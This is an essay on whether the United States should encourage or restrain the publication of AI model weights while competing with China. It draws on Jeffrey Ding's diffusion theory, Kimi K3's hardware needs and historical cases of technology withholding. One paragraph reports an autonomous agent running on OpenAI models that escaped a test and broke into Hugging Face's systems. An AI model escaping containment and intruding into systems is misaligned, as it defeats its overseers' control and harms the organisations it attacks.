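# Sharing AI model weights or keeping them: which better serves a country competing with China

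## What model weights are and what happens when they are shared

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model and run it without asking permission. A government competing with China in AI can encourage its companies to do either. In the United States, where most of the debate takes place, people disagree sharply about which to encourage.

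Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) calls policies that would hold back American publishers of weights the "greatest single potential threat" to the country's leadership in AI. It argues that people everywhere adopt the best model they can get, whichever country it comes from, so if American companies do not publish good models, others will take the lead in open models. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in July 2026 that a world dominated by published models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. OpenAI makes its money mostly by selling access, but many policymakers also favour models that stay with their developers because they assume such models are safer and easier to control, American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*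 reports.

Safety explains some of this disagreement. But two officials who worry equally about safety, and who both want their country ahead of China, can still disagree because "ahead" has two meanings. If one official means having models that China does not have, publishing the best American model ends the lead that day. The other may mean using AI in more factories, hospitals and offices than China does, and getting more out of it there. A model that only a few rich American firms can afford or adapt does little for that goal, and a Chinese copy may be acceptable if American firms make better use of the model than Chinese firms do. The two officials would also argue over facts, such as how soon China will build an equally good model anyway, but they could settle most of those and still disagree.

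### Weights, training and running a model

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a model's calculation affects another. Weights start out more or less random. In training, the developer's computers feed the model a huge quantity of text, images or worked problems, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a great many times. For a leading model, training takes thousands of specialised chips and is the expensive part of development. The finished weights are stored in a file. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input, so someone who has the file needs neither the training data nor the developer's cooperation to run the model.

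Running the model means loading that file into the memory of suitable chips, which use the numbers to calculate a response to an input. The response is made up of tokens, each about the length of a short word, and the chips repeat the calculation for each one.

The weights of a large model can fit on a portable hard drive. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them to produce any one token, according to *Kimi K3*, the page Moonshot AI provides with the weights. Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits, or half a byte, each. If it stored all of them that way, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The full download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

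Anyone who has the weights can also train them further, for example on hospital records or Portuguese case law. Engineers call this fine-tuning, and it costs a small fraction of the original training. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of when publishing weights does more good than harm, assumes that capable users will do this to a published model.

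### From closed to open source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send inputs through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive outputs, and the developer can monitor their requests, refuse some of them, raise the price, or cut off a customer or a whole country. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer usually keeps the training data and code. An open-source model in the strict sense also includes the training data and code, so that others can study how it was made and rebuild it.

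In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and Olmo, from the institute Ai2, as examples of fully open source models. Nvidia's Nemotron models are an in-between case because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but withholds some.

Few commercially important models are strictly open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released a national model in full, including its weights, data and code. People still use the term loosely. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) is about Kimi K3, but the programmer Simon Willison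 (2026) noticed that Moonshot, the model's developer, consistently calls it "open weight".

A rival country that gets only a model's weights has a finished product, but if it also gets the training data and code, it learns how to make the next one. Developers reveal some of this knowledge when they publish technical reports on their methods, as Moonshot did for K3, but a report reveals much less than the data would.

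### What changes on publication

Moonshot needed a very large training run to produce the first copy of K3, but now that the weights are published, each further copy requires only a download. A hospital in Ohio and a ministry in Chengdu can run the same weights at the same time without making each other's answers worse. Economists call a good with this property non-rival.

The developer also cannot control who gets the model. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, so blocking downloads from one country stops only people with no contacts elsewhere. Developers do try to set limits through licences. Under K3's licence, a company that resells the model as a cloud service and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, a threshold that Interconnected calls "comically low". Other licences require credit in the product's name or rule out certain uses. But a licence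 works only if a court enforces it or people fear that one will, and Lambert notes that courts have yet to test much of this. Enforcing an American licence that shut out Chinese firms would depend largely on Chinese courts.

Nobody can take the copies back. If the developer of a closed model finds after release that it helps people make something dangerous, the developer can alter the model or withdraw it. The publisher of an open model can release a better version and hope that people switch. For this reason, Commey's baseline calculation includes a one-off penalty for publication, in addition to any harm from ordinary misuse. Nobody has a list of who holds the copies either, so when Meinhardt and colleagues wanted to know how far Chinese models had spread, they had to rely on download counts, the number of modified versions that people upload, and usage figures from a few cloud services.

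So a government that wants its own firms to have public weights has to accept that China gets them on the same day. No subsidy or choice of website changes this. A developer can of course hand weights privately to selected companies under contract, but then they are no longer public, and most firms in the country go without. (Keeping weights private does not guarantee that China goes without a comparable model, which it may build, steal or copy from the outputs of the original.)

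The same thing happened in the summer of 2026, this time with a Chinese model, Moonshot's K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, began selling access immediately, and published the weights on 27 July. Google Cloud, an American service, had instructions for running it ready that day. By that evening, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to competing hosts. Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot's licence let it ask the larger hosts for a share of the proceeds, but the company had no way to reserve the model for Chinese firms.

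In the same month, an autonomous agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company whose website hosts much of the world's published AI. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because the material contained real attack code. It finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Brookings, it used a compressed version that Nvidia had made. Nvidia could modify the model and Hugging Face could use it without anyone in China having to agree. The episode shows how little control a developer has over a model once its weights are published, though it is little evidence of which kind of model is safer in general.

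### Downloadable is not yet usable

Model weights can be available to download but hard to run, especially for a model as large as K3. Moonshot recommends running K3 on a "supernode" of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that AI runs on, connected by very fast links. Commey concludes that for anyone without such equipment, a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable".

Moonshot's reason for the figure of 64 is efficiency, according to Khan's *Kimi K3* (2026), a cloud vendor's guide. Many chips that can exchange data quickly serve more users for the money. The minimum is much lower. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used free program for running models, gives the easiest set-up as 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips or 8 of AMD's MI355X. With Nvidia's B200, the minimum is 16. The limit is memory, since the chips must hold the whole 1.56 terabytes and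 still have room for users' conversations, which even a full B300 server barely manages. A cloud company could easily afford this hardware, but a small clinic could not.

Many open-weight models need far less hardware than K3. OpenAI published two in 2025 under the name gpt-oss. The larger runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. Both are also much weaker than K3.

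After a model's weights are released, outside developers often make the model easier to use. On 16 Nvidia chips, vLLM got K3 to produce 118 tokens a second for a single user. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second with the addition of a small helper model, which guesses several tokens ahead for K3 to check. Another company, Inferact, had trained and published the helper. Outsiders also improved the code for K3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. After Moonshot released the code, an independent programmer made it faster on an older Nvidia chip. Within a day, the vLLM team had validated those changes on newer chips and begun adding them to its own software. Anyone, including Moonshot, could then use the improved code.

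Firms with no chips can rent K3 from one of the hosts, but this brings back some of the risks they might have wanted to avoid. The host sees their data and can turn them away, and a government can tell the host whom to serve.

Even developers who get this far often have more trouble with running the model than with how well it performs. Mozilla surveyed 1,411 of them with the research firm SlashData, and they most often named the cost of infrastructure and computing as an obstacle (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said that the models did not perform well enough. Open models also reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools. Mozilla has long advocated open software, which makes its finding that open models lag behind more credible.

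Economists would call the chips, engineers, data and cloud services needed to get value from the weights "complements". A country can withhold complements even after the weights have been shared, and the United States does so with chips. Chip export controls require companies to get a government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to certain countries. The United States imposed such controls on China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since.

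Export controls on chips may slow the training of the next Chinese model, as Commey points out, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one that it has already trained. They also limit what China could do with American weights, because a Chinese company that downloaded an American model of K3's size would still need the chips to serve millions of users. Sharing weights while withholding chips is therefore a coherent policy, and roughly the one that American governments have favoured since July 2025.

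### The position in December 2026

The strongest models on public sale are American and closed, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks models on a combined index of test scores, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures exclude unreleased models. The Chinese lead among open models is at least a year old. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. If the American government discouraged publishing weights today, the world would still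 have plenty of open-weight models, but nearly all of the best would be Chinese. A government that wanted to encourage publication would have to decide whether to include the closed American models that are still a few months ahead.

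## Two accounts of how technology makes a country powerful

People who disagree about what it means to be ahead of China often also disagree about how countries became powerful in the past. Some believe countries did so by making important inventions and keeping rivals from matching them. Others believe the most powerful countries were those that used new technology most widely, whoever had invented it. Political scientists have developed both beliefs into theories, and governments will treat model weights quite differently depending on which they accept.

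The older theory is about leading sectors: new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the late eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. If one country's firms make nearly all the advances in such an industry, they can sell to the whole world with little competition, and the profits help pay for more research and for armed forces. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, has summarised the theory as the claim that great powers rise through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*). American policymakers reasoned this way in the 1980s, when they feared that Japan would become the leading economy because its companies dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, as Wellisz recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024).

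An official who accepts this theory will want the country to monopolise innovation, so that for as long as possible no other country can produce or use the most advanced technology. That means paying for frontier research, training brilliant scientists and stopping their results from leaking abroad. Such an official would see letting anyone download the best American model as an obvious mistake.

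Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the theory gets the history wrong. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, most industries can use it, and its users invent further things to get the most out of it. Ding argues that no country can keep all the advances in something so broad to itself, so several leading economies usually have the technology at about the same time. The country that pulls ahead is the one with the fastest diffusion, meaning the spread and productive use of the technology among firms, public bodies and people.

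Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of technology within a country. Technology also spreads to third countries and to rivals, and publishing weights makes all three easier at once. When people praise diffusion in the debate about weights, it matters which country's diffusion they mean.

### From invention to use

Economists distinguish the invention of a technology from its first practical use, which they call innovation, and from its later diffusion. Leading-sector theorists concentrate on innovation. Ding's (2023) written testimony for a Senate hearing, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, defined a country's innovation capacity as its ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, and its diffusion capacity as its ability to spread them "across productive processes". Ding accepted that the two often go together, because the country that pioneers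 a method has a head start in adopting it and foreigners may lack know-how that the inventors never wrote down. But education, openness to trade and the institutions that pass technology between organisations also affect adoption, and latecomers sometimes adopt a technology faster than the pioneer did.

Ding also cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, came from knowledge that originated abroad. The American share is probably lower, since most of these countries are far smaller than the United States, but even a leading economy gets a good deal of its growth from ideas from abroad.

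The theories also differ over timing. A country that dominates a leading sector benefits most in the early years, before others catch up. The benefits of a general-purpose technology take decades to arrive, because firms have to reorganise around it. Ding gives the example of factory electrification in an interview with The New Bazaar, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Factory owners gained little at first, because they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout to suit. Ding expects the benefits of AI to take decades too, even if AI systems start to improve themselves, because firms will still have to reorganise and people will have to deploy and monitor the systems.

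A government that wants diffusion therefore needs different institutions from one that wants a monopoly. Ding puts most weight on schools, universities and technical associations that give large numbers of people the engineering skills to use a new technology. In his words, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Engineers turn one firm's techniques into standard methods, which makes the technology easier for other firms to adopt. Kuo (2025) records in *Transcript* Ding's view that a country needs a Silicon Valley less than it needs good channels from there to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

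Electric vehicles and AI show how the theories can lead to different conclusions about China. Chinese firms lead the world in electric vehicles, a new and fast-growing industry. This should alarm someone who believes in leading sectors, but it does not alarm Ding. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he proposes asking whether advances in one technology transform the other. AI is changing the electric vehicle industry, for instance by predicting when a part will need maintenance, but better electric vehicles do very little for AI and have essentially one use, transport. He concludes that electric vehicles may matter a great deal for the climate and for carmakers but will not change China's long-run growth much.

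This is a helpful way to compare two technologies, but it shows only that AI is the more general of the pair, not that it is general enough to be classed with electricity. It also doesn't work for every pair, because better chips improve AI and AI helps engineers design better chips.

### Three industrial revolutions and the Soviet Union

Ding tested the theories on three industrial revolutions. For each one he asked whether the country that came out ahead had monopolised the leading industries or had spread a general-purpose technology more widely, and he considered other explanations, such as military threats and differences between types of capitalism. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he wanted to know how technology brought about Britain's rise, if technology drove it, which is a narrower question than why countries become great powers. The most useful criticism of his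 answers is in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews in the journal Asia Policy with a reply from Ding.

France also produced many of the major inventions of the first industrial revolution, so a shortage of French inventors cannot explain why Britain did better. Ding argues that Britain did better because its ordinary craftsmen and manufacturers knew more applied mechanics. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and businessmen. Machines and the factory system then spread through many industries. A defender of the older theory can answer that Britain also dominated cotton textiles, the standard example of a leading sector. Both theories fit Britain's success, so this case is less useful than the others for deciding between them.

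Germany and the United States both overtook Britain between 1870 and 1913, but the two theories predict different winners. Germany had the best chemists and the most admired chemical industry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Yet American productivity pulled ahead. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which a wide range of American industries adopted, and to universities and colleges that trained more mechanical engineers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, see the same pattern within chemistry, where Germany had the star scientists and the United States applied basic chemical processes in more industries. However, the United States also had far more land, minerals and customers than Germany, and three case studies cannot separate the effect of those advantages from that of its engineers.

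The third case is the most persuasive. By the late 1980s Japan had what the leading-sector theory required, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States economically. It never did, and its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding divided both economies into industries that made information technology and industries that used a lot of it, then compared their growth in total factor productivity, meaning output growth not explained by extra workers and equipment. Japan kept pace with the United States in the industries that made the technology but fell far behind in those that used it. It had a monopoly or near-monopoly on some of the period's most glamorous products, but its offices and shops were slow to benefit from computers.

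Ding blames Japan's shortage of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to set the software curriculum centrally, whereas American universities each set their own and could respond to local employers. Japan also restricted immigration, while the United States drew programmers from all over the world.

David Kang, another reviewer in Drezner and colleagues, has a simpler explanation, that Japan was too small. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's. Ding correctly puts it at about half, but even then Japan would have needed twice America's income per person to match the size of its economy. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both. In the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, and its income per person reached about 85% of the American level. China's economy is now about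 65% of the size of America's, and the gap in efficiency is much wider.

Population also cannot explain why Japanese makers of computers kept up when Japanese users of them did not. Kang's other explanation, that Japan's politicians avoided economic reforms the country needed, might explain it, because a protected retailer or bank has little reason to reorganise around computers, however many programmers it could hire. Ding's figures show where Japanese growth failed and count against the view that dominating electronics was enough, but they do not show that better computer science degrees would have restored growth.

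Wei and Solingen make a related criticism of the whole book. They argue that Ding tends to identify good training institutions by whether diffusion followed, when he should be able to say beforehand which ones will work. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He replies that the institutions changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but their function of spreading engineering knowledge stayed the same. That is a fair description of the past, but it doesn't much help a minister decide what to fund in 2026.

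The Soviet Union shows that a country can lead the world in research spending and get very little growth from it. It launched the first satellite in 1957, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. But its firms worked to production targets set by planners and had little reason of their own to adopt new methods, so most research results did not spread. Ding points out that it was the United States that built an industry on satellites. The Soviet case cannot prove that diffusion is decisive, because central planning did so much other damage.

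There is also some statistical support. One chapter of Ding's book compares the training of software engineers with the use of computers across a larger group of countries, not only the great powers. Ding's testimony also draws on a 2011 study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, in which measures of how widely information about new techniques circulated predicted later productivity better than research spending and patents did. One of these measures was the number of books published about a technology.

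### China's diffusion deficit

Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for the gap in a country that is good at producing breakthroughs but much worse at spreading them. In the journal article *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that China has such a deficit, and that people who judge the country by patents, papers and research spending overestimate it as they once overestimated the Soviet Union. He makes the same case for a wider audience in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024).

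To measure the deficit, Ding took the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, and sorted them into two groups. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. Diffusion capacity included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

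| Average world ranking, 2020 | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China ranked almost level with the United States on innovation but 20 places behind it on diffusion. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, the United States by 15 places and China by 33.

Ding's testimony gives other evidence that China lags behind the United States in adopting technology. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information and communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Chinese businesses were also slow to take up industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. Mobile payments and high-speed rail spread very quickly in China, but Ding regards them as exceptions.

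He also counted universities able to train AI engineers, defined as those with at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020 and 2021 he found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He set the standard low to measure how far competent teaching extended beyond famous institutions such as Tsinghua and Peking University. The United States also had more than twice as many AI papers coauthored by company and university researchers.

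These are rough measures. Ding decided which indicators counted as innovation and which as diffusion, and an average of rankings does not show how far apart the countries are. The university count is also imprecise, because one published researcher does not prove that a university teaches AI engineering well, and a university without one may still produce good programmers. It also gives a Chinese university with 40,000 students the same weight as an American college with 2,000. Ding chose this approach because the usual alternative, counting computer science graduates, has the real flaw of ignoring the quality of their education. The true gap in training is probably smaller than 159 to 29.

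The bigger difficulty is that the figures all describe China before ChatGPT, and some come from 2017 and 2018. Older judgements about Chinese AI have not held up well. Ding's 2023 testimony repeated the view, from an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that Chinese developers of language models were "years, not months" behind. China's best open-weight model is now about three months behind. That mistake was about innovation, and China could have excellent models and still adopt them poorly, which is what Ding means by a diffusion deficit. But anyone who relies on his figures today is assuming that Chinese adoption has changed much less since 2021 than Chinese models have.

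People now often ask whether the deficit is closing. In March 2025, on the Sinica Podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, host Kaiser Kuo asked Ding about China's new enthusiasm for open source. Ding remained confident in his October 2025 reply to Drezner and colleagues, writing that the United States was "well positioned" to win the race to diffuse AI. He cited the chapter on China in his 2024 book as evidence, so he was restating his earlier judgement rather than reporting a new measurement.

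Open weights could narrow the gap in at least one way. In 2023 Ding described a Chinese "implementation gap", meaning that language models were not yet cost-effective for small and medium-sized businesses. A good model that any Chinese cloud company can host without paying for its development addresses that problem. It helps much less with the shortage of engineers or the Communist Party's growing control of the economy. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that he thinks this control will slow AI down, because officials cannot order millions of small firms to find good uses for a general-purpose technology the way they can order a railway.

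### War, hindsight and politics

Ding limits his argument for diffusion to economic growth. He wrote in his testimony that it has "less bearing" on military power, control of supply chains and national prestige, and that officials concerned with those may be right to pay more attention to innovation. An official whose main fear is a war over Taiwan in the next few years could accept all of Ding's history and still want to keep the best models secret.

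Ding has a partial answer on military power. The first army to field an advanced system may take a long time to adopt it throughout its units, so diffusion matters inside armed forces too. Ding and Allan Dafoe have studied how electricity changed warfare, and Ding's summary in *Research* describes the effects as broad and delayed. Much of the benefit came indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy, and went to militaries that could draw on a strong electrical industry. If AI follows the same pattern, wide adoption at home will help the American armed forces in the long run. But a single model that could find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks might be very useful in its first six months, and the history of electricity gives little guidance about that.

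In the Asia Policy reviews, Drezner thinks Ding is largely right about the past but raises a different problem, which is that people recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. He thinks this makes the theory not much use to a government that has to choose now. Ding himself has given a good example in nanotechnology, which many people around the turn of the century expected to transform the economy but which has not done so yet.

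Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, searches patents for the vocabulary of a technology and counts how many technical fields it appears in. Ding told The New Bazaar that a similar comparison favours AI, since machine learning patents attract citations from a wider range of fields than biotechnology patents do. Patents are an imperfect guide, because people can patent ideas that nobody uses. For the argument about weights, though, Drezner's objection has less force than it would for a newer technology, because those who want to keep American models private generally expect AI to change most industries, and often want to keep the models private for that reason.

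Drezner's second complaint is harder to answer. If the benefits take decades, the country that will lead in 2050 may already have won, and no elected politician will get credit for helping. Ding thinks this is too pessimistic. He points to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidised chip factories and authorised training in science and engineering. He also says governments can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would become American engineers. But his account of the law somewhat supports Drezner, because the money for chip factories arrived sooner and in larger amounts than the money for training. Ding thinks this happened because a few large companies wanted the factories, while a better-educated workforce helps everyone a little, so no one lobbies for it.

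The same imbalance could affect policy on weights. A closed developer knows exactly what it would lose if the government pushed it to publish a model's weights, but the thousands of firms that might use the model don't know what they would gain, and most of them will never lobby for its release.

### What follows for model weights

Ding's theory gives governments a reason to worry less about keeping inventions secret, and it can easily be extended to argue that American companies should publish their models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument at the Senate hearing in September 2023. He said he liked Ding's argument about how quickly new technology spreads through American industry, and that open platforms therefore favoured the United States. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time.

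Ding was more cautious, according to the transcript from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2023). The chairman, Mark Warner, asked him about the danger that China's armed forces and intelligence services would learn from whatever American companies released. Ding agreed with LeCun that openness helps diffusion, especially for basic infrastructure such as internet protocols, but he was "less convinced" that it was the best way to handle powerful models. He said OpenAI had taken a good approach with ChatGPT because developers could build on the model through its API while the company set the rules, and Chinese developers could not use the model.

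This answer is consistent with his theory, in which growth depends on American firms using AI widely and well. They can do that with a closed model if access is cheap and reliable. So a government can sometimes use the same model to pursue both a monopoly on innovation and diffusion at home. The two aims conflict when the rules that keep a model from China also keep it from American users, or make it too expensive or inflexible for them.

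Ding also gave that answer in 2023, when a Chinese developer whom OpenAI turned away had no domestic model of similar quality. Such a developer can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding's preference for an API at that hearing is therefore poor evidence of what he would advise today, and so is LeCun's use of him to argue the other side.

When Senator James Lankford asked about research partnerships with Chinese organisations, Ding contrasted a "Fortress America", which lets nothing leak, with an approach in which the United States accepts some leaks and advances faster because its companies can learn from the rest of the world. He preferred the second. Part of his evidence was that the United States had relaxed its controls on satellite technology after Chinese companies found European suppliers. Lankford objected that satellites were a mature technology by then, while with AI the partners would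 be learning together from the beginning. This was a good objection, because a control is pointless when Europe sells a substitute, but in 2023 no European company supplied an equivalent to the best language models. Ding has since applied the same reasoning to chip export controls, telling China Leadership Monitor that they reflect a vision of leadership "rooted in monopolizing innovations".

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Ding whether a country should aim for the maximum rate of diffusion or the best one. Ding chose the best, because a country that rushes out an unsafe technology may provoke a backlash and end up using it less. Sensible regulation might slow adoption at first and increase it later. He also mentioned a proposal to let outside researchers study powerful models at several stages of training, which a company can allow without publishing the weights.

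Ding's most frequent recommendations do not concern weights. In his testimony he asked Congress to support community colleges that train AI workers, and to fund technology centres and field services that help small businesses adopt new techniques. At the hearing he also proposed vouchers for small firms. He wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment to get better information about where China stood. A government could do all of this with closed American models, open American models or Chinese ones.

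Ding's theory supports publishing weights only if American firms would use AI more, or better, when they can download a model than when they can only rent access to it. That is a claim about the present, so historical evidence about machine tools cannot establish it. One also has to compare the gain at home with whatever China gains from the same weights. Chinese firms may get less out of American weights than American firms do if China still has a diffusion deficit, but they may not if that deficit has closed.

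When Ding explains how engineering knowledge lowers the barrier to adoption, one of his examples is standard methods for fine-tuning a language model for a particular industry. Students and small firms learn these methods more thoroughly with a model they can examine and modify, so some open-weight models would probably help to produce the engineers he wants. They need not be the best models, since a community college could not run K3 anyway and students can learn most of the same lessons from a much smaller one.

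Engineering skill could also matter less for AI than it did for electricity. Cardiff Garcia, host of The New Bazaar, raised this with Ding in December 2024, remarking that the standard advice had changed from learning to code to learning to give instructions to an AI. Ding agreed that the necessary skills might include creativity and clear communication. If an office manager can get most of the value from AI by describing a problem well, a shortage of engineers will slow adoption less, and the price and availability of good models will matter more. That would strengthen the case for publishing weights, though a sufficiently cheap API would help the office manager just as much.

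## Four earlier attempts to withhold or share a technology

Ding compared whole economies over several decades, which is too broad to show what happens when a country withholds or shares one technology. Britain tried for generations to keep its textile machinery at home, and in 1946 it sold its best jet engines to the Soviet Union. The American telephone company AT&T licensed the transistor widely from 1952, and in the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. In each case, it matters whether the rival got the technology anyway and how much later, who gained more from it, whether it was general-purpose or a single weapon or product, and what harm the policy did to the country that chose it.

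### Britain's textile machines and the people who built them

Parliament passed its first law to keep textile technology in Britain in 1695. An act of 1718, which some books date to 1719, was meant to stop skilled craftsmen from moving to rival countries. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a history based largely on Board of Trade records, lists further acts between 1749 and 1799. They covered textile and metalworking tools, equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods, and eventually coal miners.

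Parliament had reason to worry that other countries would acquire British technology. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Lancashire man, worked for the French government for several decades, collecting samples of English tools and products and persuading experienced workers to bring their skills to France. Americans wanted the same machines. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and by the end of 1790 Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in an English mill, had a version running in Rhode Island. Parliament's bans can't explain all of that 21-year lag, because the Americans were at war with Britain for eight of those years.

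Officials found the laws very hard to enforce. Samuel Mearbeck, who emigrated with a set of cutlery tools, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he left England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line of satirical verse that blames such an oath on whoever demands it. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article. Abroad, only an energetic British consul in Philadelphia identified offenders with any consistency.

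Jeremy concludes that Britain's policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843. For those nineteen years, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine there that he might not have been allowed to export.

The bans also divided British industry. Many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors, while the firms that made the machines wanted to sell them abroad. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, records two of the objections to the bans, that they limited the market for British products and gave other countries a strong reason to develop their own machinery. A modern chip maker could object to export controls on the same grounds.

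Even if the bans were unenforceable, they may have had some effect. Smugglers who paid for insurance had higher costs than honest exporters would have had, and the risk of prosecution may have kept some artisans at home. Much of the evidence comes from parliamentary inquiries of 1824, 1825 and 1841, where machine makers who stood to gain from repeal had reason to stress how badly the bans worked. Nobody has a good estimate of how many years the bans gained Britain, but they did not prevent France or the United States from building a textile industry. A machine was often of little use without someone who understood it, and according to Grace's Guide, foreign buyers of machines or designs often still needed experienced British engineers. The people who could build a spinning machine also had skills that were useful in many industries.

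### Rolls-Royce engines for the Soviet Union

In 1946 the Soviet Union had good aircraft designers and poor jet engines. Its first jet fighters used engines captured in Germany, the Jumo 004 and BMW 003. According to The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*, these wore out quickly and lacked the thrust for the next generation of fighters, so Soviet engineers suggested buying the Rolls-Royce Nene. The aviation historian Ilya Grinberg, interviewed for Air & Space Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West*, quotes Stalin as asking, "Who in their right mind would sell anything like this to us?" Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, wanted better relations with Moscow and agreed to the sale, on a promise that the engines would have no military use.

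Sources disagree on the number of engines. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had received 35 Nenes and 30 of the smaller Derwents between 1946 and 1948, while This Day in Aviation gives a total of 55 engines, all bought in 1947. Either number was enough for the Soviet Union to copy the Nene. According to FlightGlobal's parliamentary report, the Soviet Union had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with a Nene in it by July 1948, and by October 1949 the aircraft had reached squadrons and Soviet factories were making an almost exact copy of the engine. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair* puts production in 1950, the year the Korean War began, at more than 200 MiG-15s a month. China later built a version of the engine under a Soviet licence.

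The minister also told Parliament that Britain had been about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in jet engines in 1946, and that the sale had cut this lead by about two years. This official estimate may be biased, because a Conservative government was describing a Labour government's mistake. But that would, if anything, have tempted ministers to exaggerate the damage. Even on their figures, the Soviet Union would have developed comparable engines by itself within a few years.

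If the MiG-15 had reached its squadrons in October 1951 instead of October 1949, it would have missed more than a year of the Korean War, where it came as an unwelcome surprise to American pilots. This assumes that Soviet designers would have found no other adequate engine in the meantime. A two-year delay that would hardly matter in the history of cotton spinning can matter a lot when the technology is a weapon and a war is fought during the delay.

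The Soviet Union wanted the Nene for military aircraft, although jet engines later transformed civil aviation too. Britain was paid for a few dozen engines but gained no lasting improvement in relations with Moscow, and the sale angered the United States, its most important ally. The US government warned that another such sale "might have very far-reaching results in other matters" between the two governments. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a country losing more than it gained by sharing.

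### The transistor

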